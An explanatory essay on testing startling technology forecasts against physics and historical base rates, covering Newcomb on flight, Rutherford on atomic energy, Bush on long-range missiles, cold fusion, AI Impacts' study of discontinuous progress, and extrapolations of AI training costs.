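Physics can set firmer limits than economics, because investment cannot change how much energy a reaction releases. Scientists have often used physical calculations to dismiss inventions before anyone built them. Simon Newcomb on flight, Ernest Rutherford on atomic power and Vannevar Bush on long-range missiles all reasoned from sound physics, but they compared the invention with the performance of devices they already knew. The physicists who rejected cold fusion in 1989 compared the claim with a measured property of the reaction itself, and their rejection has held.

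### Newcomb and the flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, 1901), the leading American astronomer Simon Newcomb used geometry to assess whether ordinary invention could produce a flying machine. Doubling every dimension of a machine raises its weight eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. The sizes of flying animals seemed to support this. They range from insects up to the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal.

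Newcomb returned to the argument in October 1903 in the magazine the Independent. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of that article, describes an imaginary inventor whose machine fits in a match case and can carry one button. A copy twice as large could carry two or three buttons but not four. Newcomb asked how many more times the machine could be enlarged before it could not hold itself up.

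If the doubled machine carries three buttons, the original must weigh a quarter of a button. The other weights in the table, also given in buttons, follow from this.

| Size | Total lift at the original speed | Weight of machine | Load it can carry | Speed needed to carry the original proportion of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2 times |
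| 5 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 0 | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 80 | 128 | cannot fly | 2.8 times |

At the original speed, the machine can barely lift itself once it is five times its first size. But lift also grows with the square of speed. The standard formula is

lift = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A machine of twice the size can therefore make up for its relatively small wings by flying 1.4 times as fast. A loaded Boeing 747 weighs roughly a hundred times as much per square metre of wing as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and it takes off much faster.

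So the geometry sets no maximum size, but larger machines need more power for their weight. Power is drag times speed. If drag stays the same fraction of the weight, the doubled machine has eight times the drag and about 1.4 times the speed, so it needs about 11 times the power from an engine that weighs eight times as much. Newcomb estimated that a doubled engine would deliver more than four but less than eight times the power. With engines of one fixed design, larger machines would therefore eventually fail. The digest reports Newcomb's appeal to "a law of nature which we are bound to accept", but the limit also depended on the strength and lightness of the engines and materials of the day.

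In 1901 Newcomb had said that a suitable metal would remove the limit. It would have to be so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, and strong enough to make a powerful, light engine. Aluminium nearly met the weight requirement, since a sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes. It wouldn't be nearly stiff enough, but the Wrights did not need a stiff sheet because they stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced two wings, one above the other, into a rigid frame. Their petrol engine weighed about 80 kg and gave about 12 horsepower. On 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the Independent article, it powered a machine with a total weight of about 340 kg that carried a man into the air.

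Some of the evidence against Newcomb was available earlier. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kg for roughly a kilometre. Newcomb also asked in the 1903 article how a pilot could land, since an aeroplane that slows down begins to fall. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes the passage: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." By then, glider pilots had been landing for years by losing their speed just above the ground, and the Wrights had made hundreds of glides in 1902.

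In the same 1903 article, quoted by Today in Science History, Newcomb expected that the twentieth century would probably reveal natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. Newcomb's mistake was to think that flight depended on discovering them. In October 1908, after Wilbur Wright had flown before crowds in France, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb still did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

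### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

On 11 September 1933, at a scientific meeting in Leicester, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on changing one element into another. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces The Times's account from the next day. Rutherford said that a collision might release much more energy than the proton had supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in these transformations "was talking moonshine".

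The remark concerned experiments like those of John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who fired protons at light elements. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, describes their apparatus, which gave protons an energy of up to 700,000 electronvolts (0.7 MeV) and split lithium nuclei into two alpha particles. Each split releases about 17 MeV, or 25 times the proton's energy, so one proton in 25 would have to split a nucleus to break even. Fewer than one in a million did, because nuclei repel protons and most protons lost their energy to electrons. The beam used more than 40,000 times as much energy as the reactions released.

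The low hit rate was a property of beams of charged particles, not a law of nature like conservation of energy. Rutherford's calculation also treated each collision separately, with the machine supplying a new proton for every one. According to Europhysics News (2011), his remark is true "for a single reaction", but a chain reaction changes the situation.

Whether Rutherford's 1933 remark about atomic energy was wrong depends on its wording, and newspapers and books disagree about what he said. A cable in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reported him as saying that experiments had proved hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine. One later account limits the remark to the means and knowledge available in 1933, which makes it correct. Another adds that he believed scientists would probably never control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which makes it a failed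 forecast. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the prospect. That is hard to test, because a sincere sceptic would have spoken in much the same way.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He recalled thinking of the neutron, a particle identified only the year before. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and nobody would have to supply a new particle each time.

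Suppose that each reaction causes k further reactions on average. One initial neutron then produces

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

reactions in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. With k at 0.5 the total is two reactions, and with k at 0.99 it is a hundred. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the reactions continue until the fuel runs low or something interrupts them. With k at 2, about 80 rounds of doubling are enough to split half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's energy balance is the case where k is zero.

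Szilard understood the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent Szilard applied for in 1934 and finds most of it confused. Its main example passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and needs a particle made of two neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. That chain could not grow, and each pair of reactions would release about 3.3 MeV, compared with about 200 MeV for the splitting of one uranium nucleus. Szilard also hoped that beryllium would emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed. It can, but the reaction uses up 1.67 MeV instead of releasing energy. He had been misled partly by an incorrect published value for the mass of helium.

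Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable to dismiss Szilard's scheme before 1939. A commenter on the post objects that physics was unsettled in 1934 and that Rutherford had speculated about double neutrons as early as 1920. Both can be right. Szilard's device would not have worked, but his general argument correctly identified the gap in Rutherford's. Most scientists kept to the older view. In April 1936, Science News ran the headline "Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses".

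Chemists in Berlin found the missing element in December 1938, when they discovered that neutrons split uranium. A colleague recalls on Web of Stories that Szilard came to Washington and explained that a chain reaction was possible if uranium gave off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) dates the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942, nine years after the Leicester speech. Within three more years, atomic bombs had raised explosive power per kilogram several thousandfold.

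### Bush and the long-range missile

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, dismissed the idea of a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city. Time's *Defense* (1964) quotes him as saying, "I don't think anybody in the world knows how to do such a thing". He was confident that nobody would do it "for a very long period of time to come" and wished the public would stop thinking about it.

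The first sentence was true. The best rocket at the time, the German V-2, carried about a ton some 200 miles and often missed by several miles. Early atomic bombs weighed five tons and were effective within about half a mile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A missile would therefore have had to carry five times the V-2's load 15 times as far, about 3,000 miles, and land within half a mile of its target, an error of no more than one part in 6,000.

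Range was the easiest of these to solve on paper. A warhead needs a speed of about 5.8 km a second to travel 3,000 miles. At the V-2's exhaust speed of about 2.1 km a second, the rocket equation requires a missile to weigh e^(5.8/2.1), or about 16, times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out, even before allowing for gravity and air resistance. The V-2's ratio was about three. Designers could overcome this by building a rocket in stages and dropping the empty ones. The historian McDougall describes German wartime plans for a staged rocket with a range of 3,200 miles, and calls the design the first intercontinental missile on paper.

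Other informed people were less doubtful than Bush. Theodore von Kármán's 1945 survey of military science for the American air forces, included in the volume by Gorn and von Kármán, has a figure titled "6000-Mile Rocket". In January 1946 the newspaper report *Radar Rockets* quoted Levin Campbell, the army's retiring chief of ordnance, as thinking it possible that rockets could reach any point in the world. Neither man had a design that met Bush's conditions, but both treated them as engineering problems.

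The air force began work on a missile that had to carry a 5,000-pound warhead 5,000 miles and strike within a mile of the target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. Its engineers saved weight by letting pressurised fuel tanks hold up the rocket and by making the nose cone separate after the engines stopped. The air force ended the programme in 1947 to save money, before the engineers could solve the accuracy problem.

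Later changes in bombs reduced both of Bush's difficulties. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that designers could make nuclear warheads compact enough for a missile, and more powerful warheads did not need to land so close. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002), an air force science adviser, recalls that after the Soviet bomb, a miss of "even a few tens of miles" might be good enough. That seems generous, because the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's power. A bomb 500 times as powerful as the early ones would extend a damage radius of half a mile to about four miles. Even so, guidance accurate to four miles is much easier to build than guidance accurate to half a mile.

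The United States started a crash programme in May 1954 and had its first operational missile, the Atlas, late in 1959. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1957. Whether 12 or 14 years is "a very long period" is debatable, and Bush gave no date. General Thomas Power gave one in 1947, correctly predicting that long-range bombing would rely on subsonic bombers alone for the next ten years.

Most of the delay came before anyone made a serious attempt. Time attributes the late start to arguments like Bush's, and the crash programme took only five and a half years. An influential sceptic can therefore make a forecast of slow progress come partly true, and the length of the delay alone doesn't show how much of it was due to the physics.

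### Neutrons and cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had placed a palladium rod inside a coil of platinum wire in a flask of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An electric current drove deuterium into the palladium, where they believed its nuclei were fusing. Physics Today reported their claim of more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours, along with neutrons and tritium, two products of fusion.

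Physicists already knew what deuterium fusion produces. About half of the reactions give helium-3 and a neutron and release 3.3 MeV. The other half give tritium and a proton and release 4.0 MeV. Two average reactions therefore yield 7.3 MeV and one neutron, and since 1 MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, that is 1.17 × 10⁻¹² joules for each neutron. One watt is one joule a second, so

1 ÷ (1.17 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 8.5 × 10¹¹ neutrons a second,

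or nearly a trillion. At 10 watts, a single cubic centimetre of palladium would emit more than eight trillion.

At a metre from an unshielded one-watt source of these neutrons, a person would exceed the usual annual limit for radiation workers in under ten seconds and could receive a fatal dose within a few hours. The encyclopedia essay *Does cold fusion exist* says that if Pons and Fleischmann's heat had come from fusion as people then understood it, the neutrons "would have killed them". Both men were unharmed, and the neutrons they reported were millions of times too few to account for the heat.

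The argument against cold fusion relied on a limit on the heat that ordinary deuterium fusion could produce with so few neutrons. Physicists derived this limit from many measurements of the reaction that Pons and Fleischmann cited. Better equipment could not raise it, whereas a better engine could raise Newcomb's limit on flight. Even if physicists had overestimated the neutron output a thousandfold, a one-watt cell would still have emitted almost a billion neutrons a second, which detectors would have found easily.

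Defenders replied that the heat came from a different reaction. Pons and Fleischmann's paper attributed most of it to an unknown nuclear process. A popular suggestion was that two deuterium nuclei fuse into ordinary helium-4 without releasing a neutron, and the surrounding metal absorbs the energy. Physicists knew that this reaction occurs in only a tiny fraction of deuterium fusions and normally emits a powerful gamma ray. The metal would have to bring the nuclei together at room temperature, suppress the usual reactions almost completely and absorb the gamma ray's energy.

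The neutron calculation cannot rule out a reaction that emits no neutrons, but the proposed reaction would produce helium. Each fusion into helium-4 releases 23.8 MeV, so 10 watts for 120 hours would produce about 10¹⁸ helium atoms, or 0.04 cubic centimetres of gas. Laboratories can easily measure that amount, but about eight litres of ordinary air contain as much helium, so experimenters have to exclude small leaks before a positive result means much.

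Szilard's 1934 proposal also relied on an unknown reaction, but it deserved more patience than cold fusion because it was compatible with existing measurements. Nobody had yet checked most of the 92 elements for the property he needed. Cold fusion's defenders needed a well-measured reaction to behave differently inside a metal. They also had to explain a result they said already existed, and an error in measuring the heat was a simpler explanation.

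Measuring heat in such a cell is difficult, and accidents can be misleading. *The Cold Fusion Story* (Krivit, 2006), a sympathetic account, describes an early cell that destroyed itself in 1985, melting part of its palladium and leaving a crater in the concrete floor. Krivit lists radioactivity at three times the background level among the effects. Such cells produce hydrogen and oxygen, and an explosion of these gases could have caused much of the damage without any fusion.

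Researchers had to repeat the experiments to settle whether they produced the claimed heat. Many laboratories tried in 1989, and most found nothing. One underground search with several detectors found no neutrons from fusion, but it did find false signals that could be mistaken for them. A Google-funded team that looked again reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion.

### Lists of foolish dismissals

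People defending an improbable claim often cite past experts who were wrong. Newcomb complained about this in 1901, two years before the Wrights flew, and expected his critics to hold up the names of mistaken philosophers "as a warning example". His article gives a counterexample. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and scientists who called the idea absurd were ridiculed. The scientists were right, but the episode has been forgotten and doesn't appear in lists of past expert judgments.

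Newcomb objected to the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." He now regularly appears on lists of mistaken skeptics, including the one in *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website about a perpetual-motion wheel. A letter in *Invention & Technology* used past breakthroughs in the same way to defend Joseph Newman's "energy machine", which the US Patent Office had dismissed as perpetual motion. Government tests found that the machine gave out less energy than it took in.

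Suppose that experts reject 1,000 extraordinary claims and are wrong about ten, and that writers record all ten mistakes but only five of the 990 correct rejections. Their readers would see experts being wrong in 10 of 15 cases, or 67%, when the true rate was 1%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good count of real dismissals, but the distortion is large whenever writers are much more likely to record a mistake than a correct rejection. The dismissals by Newcomb, Rutherford and Bush are famous because they turned out to be wrong, so they can show how physical arguments fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

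*Newcomb's paper*, a message on a physics mailing list, quotes William Beaty, who draws a more careful lesson from the same case. He says that no disproof from theory alone is completely trustworthy. That is true, but almost no belief is completely certain, and this gives no reason to treat perpetual motion and aeroplanes as equally likely.

Quotation can make the dismissals look worse than they were. Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) reproduces Newcomb's line about the watchmaker whose flyer would carry only an insect, but omits the opening words "But as the case stands" and the sentence about a better metal. In 1911 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* said that Newcomb had called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", but the passage it quoted in support covered only "known substances", known machines and known forces. Newcomb later combined parts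 of the 1901 and 1903 articles into one essay in *Side-Lights on Astronomy*, so a quotation from that essay may date from either year.

Some dismissals have no identifiable author. *What Remains for Inventors*, an old Scientific American editorial, attributes the belief that invention had nearly reached its end to "some short-sighted people" without naming them. Other dismissals are credited to famous people who probably never made them. Many books report that Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office in 1899, said that everything that can be invented has been invented. Nobody has found a record of Duell saying it, and the humour magazine Punch had printed almost the same words as a joke in its almanack for that year.

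## How often technologies have broken their own trends

The famous dismissals of flight and atomic energy can't show how often startling forecasts come true, because nobody counted the forecasts that failed. One substitute is to count how often technologies have leapt far ahead of their past progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group wanted to know whether AI might advance abruptly, so it looked for abrupt advances in 38 trends, from the span of bridges to the warmest temperature at which a material superconducts. It last substantially changed the results in 2020.

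The researchers found ten events that clearly put a technology at least a century ahead of its trend. Such leaps are rare, so a critic who rejected every forecast of one would usually be right, but would be wrong about every leap that did happen.

### Converting a jump into years

The researchers began with around ninety suggestions. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, for each technology they then looked for a measure with enough historical data, and set aside many suggestions for which they found none.

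A discontinuity is a jump far above the past trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend.

If the trend is exponential, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences:

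years ahead = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ r − years since the last value,

where r is the earlier growth rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* applies this to energy per kilogram. Gunpowder, which the data place around the year 800, had about half the power of TNT. The best explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times the power of TNT, so the record had grown by about 0.11% a year for more than eleven centuries. In 1945 the Nagasaki bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, counting the weight of the whole bomb. That is roughly 2,400 times the 1942 record, and at the old rate it would have taken 6,800 years. The group rounds this to 7,000.

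The researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. They call a jump robust if one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The distinction matters because a small advance can count as a large jump when the trend is slow. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, by about two metres. The record had risen by little more than a centimetre a year since 10,000 BC, so those two metres count as 138 years of progress. The researchers classed the jump as large but not robust.

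### Ten leaps of a century or more

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained at least one large jump, meaning a century or more. The trends contained 88 jumps in total, 39 of them large, and the researchers judged 14 of the large ones robust. Those 14 came from only ten events, because one event can move several related measures. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, accounts for three, because the researchers tracked three versions of the record for tallest structure.

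*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events. The table's "years ahead" column gives the group's results, some of them rounded. The last column recalculates each jump from the same data, replacing linear trends with exponential ones and vice versa.

| Event | Measure | Trend used | Years ahead | Years ahead with the other trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Exponential | 8,500 | 36,000 |
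| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | Exponential | 400 | 1,600–1,800 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Linear | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Linear | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Linear | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Linear | 351 | 100 |
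| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Linear | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | Exponential | 6,800 | 3.8 million |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Linear | 500 | 28 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | Linear | 140 | 33 |

Some famous advances in AI do not appear in the table. AlexNet, a neural network entered in the annual ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, mislabelled 16.4% of images, when every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. Much of the field switched to neural networks because of its success. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it only three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on whether one measures progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal.

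That result is weak evidence of how abrupt AlexNet was, because the contest had run for only two years before it. The best error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points a year. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been just under ten years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a discontinuity.

The record for chess is longer. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate, came in 2008, when the testers switched some programs to faster computers and a strong new program took first place. The trend did not break when computers overtook the best human players during this period.

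### How the measure and the curve change the count

A technology can jump on one measure but not on another. Atomic bombs greatly increased energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same energy from an atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 1946, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out everything else in a conventional bomb.

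The telegraph result depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time to send 140 characters, a length the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. The 1858 cable took more than 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed after six weeks. Grace estimates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

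The shape of the trend matters as much. The researchers chose between a straight line and an exponential by judging which fitted the earlier data better. They used a straight line for seven of the ten events in the table. Five of those seven leaps would fall below a century with an exponential, though the straight line may well be the better choice in each case.

The contrast is even sharper for ship size. Royal Navy warships account for 19 of the 88 jumps if their growth was linear or exponential. But their growth also fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date, and against that curve none of the 19 counts as a jump. The Great Eastern's lead over the trend falls from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, so no ship launched in 1858, however large, could have been much further ahead than that. Shipbuilders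 seem to have taken about forty years to build a bigger ship, so the curve that made the Great Eastern look ordinary soon failed as a forecast.

The count can also rise if the researchers split a technology's history into several trend lines. Land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years' progress with one straight line, but four with several.

### Why the frequencies are upper bounds

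Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so this percentage is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. However, the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the percentage too low. The data also contain mistakes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), which found no jump of more than ten years, has carried a note since January 2023 about uncorrected errors that probably don't affect its conclusion.

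Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tries to avoid the selection problem. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not chosen them for abruptness. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had probably had a discontinuity, 12 of them a big one. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test of being large and robust. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, about a quarter of the 32%.

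Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgments are looser. He warns that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. He also thinks the "robust" label excludes real leaps for which the data are poor, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press. A commenter on the post noted that AI Impacts had investigated eight of his 50 technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust, but eight cases are too few to settle the rate.

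### Rejecting every forecast of a century-sized leap

On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. If forecasts of century-sized leaps came true equally often, 14 out of 1,000 would be right. Someone who rejected all 1,000 would be correct 986 times but would miss every leap that happened, however good the evidence for it was.

The accuracy figure also weights all cases equally. Large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. Someone who ignored these jumps would rarely be wrong, but their errors would often involve the most important advances.

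The rule would be better if it left room for evidence. With 14 true forecasts and 986 false ones, the odds against a forecast are about 70 to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 70 makes the odds about even. For example, if 70% of the true forecasts and 1% of the false ones passed a test, about ten of each would pass, so a forecast that passed would have about an even chance of coming true.

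A physical measurement can be strong evidence of this kind. By early 1939 physicists knew that splitting a uranium nucleus released tens of millions of times as much energy as a typical chemical reaction. This showed that a bomb, if anyone could build one, could be far more powerful than any chemical explosive, which nobody could have learned from the history of gunpowder and TNT.

The 70 to 1 is only an illustration, because the 1.4% is a share of data points in hand-picked trends, not a share of forecasts. Most of those data points are ordinary advances, such as a slightly longer bridge, where nobody had predicted a leap. People who forecast a leap usually have some reason to, which could make their success rate higher than 1.4%. But failed forecasts of perpetual-motion machines far outnumber successes like the atomic bomb, which could make the rate lower. Finding the real rate would require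 collecting forecasts of century-sized leaps, including forgotten ones that failed.

Even within the dataset, the base rate depends on the length of the period considered. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any year, or 1% over a decade, but the chance that a trend would have one at some point in the whole period studied was about one in three. A critic who quotes any of these figures has to match it to the period the forecast covers.

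The size of a century's progress also varies enormously. At the old growth rate of explosives, a century brought an improvement of only 12%. Internet traffic doubled every year around 2000, and a century at that rate would have multiplied it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A series growing that fast will never contain a century-sized jump, and no forecaster would predict one. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that raising the cost of the largest AI projects from $100 million to $1 trillion at once would equal less than four years of growth at the pace of the time. Many startling AI forecasts assume that a fast trend will continue, so the frequency of broken trends is the wrong base rate for them.

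### Disputes over the lessons

A commenter on Sempere's post called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress "almost completely useless" for judging the risks of AI, arguing that with enough research someone can always find a measure on which an upheaval looks gradual. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people it affected. European ships, for example, improved over centuries but reached the Aztecs suddenly. Sempere replied that he had not searched for smooth measures, and that he had counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it in several steps.

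The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in a debate with the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the economy gradually and cites the smooth history of other technologies. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI when its IQ rises from 5 to 15, and society changes completely when it rises from 66 to 200. Someone who later plots the right quantity will find the same growth rate in both years.

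*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI, applies this objection to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may improve along a straight line, but nobody can tell in advance which level corresponds to a given skill at chess. This is a good reason not to infer a technology's effects from a smooth graph. It is less of a problem for the narrower use of the data here, since a magnitude check concerns whether a particular number will reach a particular value.

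Alexander also describes how each side picks its own examples. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, while Christiano prefers chess programs and ships. Ships are a weak example for Christiano because the Great Eastern was either 400 years or about a dozen years ahead of its trend, depending on the curve used.

### Which features went with a jump

Grace found that the jumps were most clearly linked to the kind of quantity measured. AI Impacts separated measures of how well a product does its job, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day, from measures of a single desirable feature, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends in product performance had a large jump.

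A likely reason is that people can make a large jump in one feature if they sacrifice others. Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the Great Eastern about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, but they carried small payloads and were too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. Forecasts that someone will build one enormous example therefore deserve less suspicion than forecasts of an equal jump in usefulness.

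Jumps also occurred when a fast-improving technology first became able to do a task that a slower-improving one had dominated. Four of the ten events were faster ways to send a message, a passenger or a weapon across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919, one had enough range to make the crossing, and it flew at about four times the speed of the best liner.

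Missiles had to produce a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must reach thousands of miles an hour, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the leap. The leap was not visible in past records, so a critic should also check for a rival technology that is improving quickly but does not yet meet the conditions for the record.

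Jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and the counts include jumps that were not robust. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who has just seen a trend break should not expect the old rate to return.

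## The cost of AI training compared with Apollo and national income

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Others soon calculated that at this pace a single run would cost more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo within a few years, and correctly concluded that the pace could not last. But in 2022 forecasters who relied partly on the same reasoning predicted far too little spending. By 2026 the large technology companies were investing a share of American GDP about four times NASA's in 1966.

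### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* covers well-known results from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, in 2017. For most of them, the researchers counted the operations in one pass through the network and multiplied by the number of passes. Where they lacked those details, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show the trend because the computation in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold. It had doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

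Chips did more computation per dollar than before, but most of the growth in training compute came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the absolute limits seemed far away. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware.

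### Calculating the years left

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, turned computation into dollars to see how long anyone could afford this. If a run costs C today and the cost grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it costs C × gᵗ. Setting this equal to the most anyone could pay, M, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(M ÷ C) ÷ ln g.

The annual growth factor of cost, g, is the growth factor of computation divided by that of computation per dollar. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months for computation, which is a 10.8-fold increase each year. Computation per dollar had been rising tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or 1.2- to 1.8-fold a year, so the cost of the largest run was growing 6.1- to 8.9-fold a year.

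Carey took $10 million as the present cost, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero including its preliminary experiments, and $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, as the ceiling for a government. That is a 20,000-fold increase, which would take about 4.5 years if the cost grew 8.9-fold a year and 5.5 years if it grew 6.1-fold. Carey published a figure of five to six years because he subtracted a yearly rate from a number of years, which made the cost grow a little too slowly. He put the limit for a private company at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, which shortened the time to roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. New chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years to the time a government would take to reach its ceiling. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless AI drastically reshaped the economy.

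The table shows how the answer changes with the ceiling and the growth rate, starting from $10 million.

| Yearly growth of cost | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion | Years to $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9-fold | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 6.1-fold | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 2.4-fold | 8.7 | 11.3 | 13.9 |

Raising the ceiling a hundredfold, from $20 billion to $2 trillion, adds about two and a half years if the cost grows 6.1-fold a year. Cutting the growth rate from 6.1-fold to 2.4-fold adds nearly six years at the $200 billion ceiling. Someone using this check can therefore be badly wrong about how much a country would pay and still get roughly the right date, but only if the growth rate stays the same.

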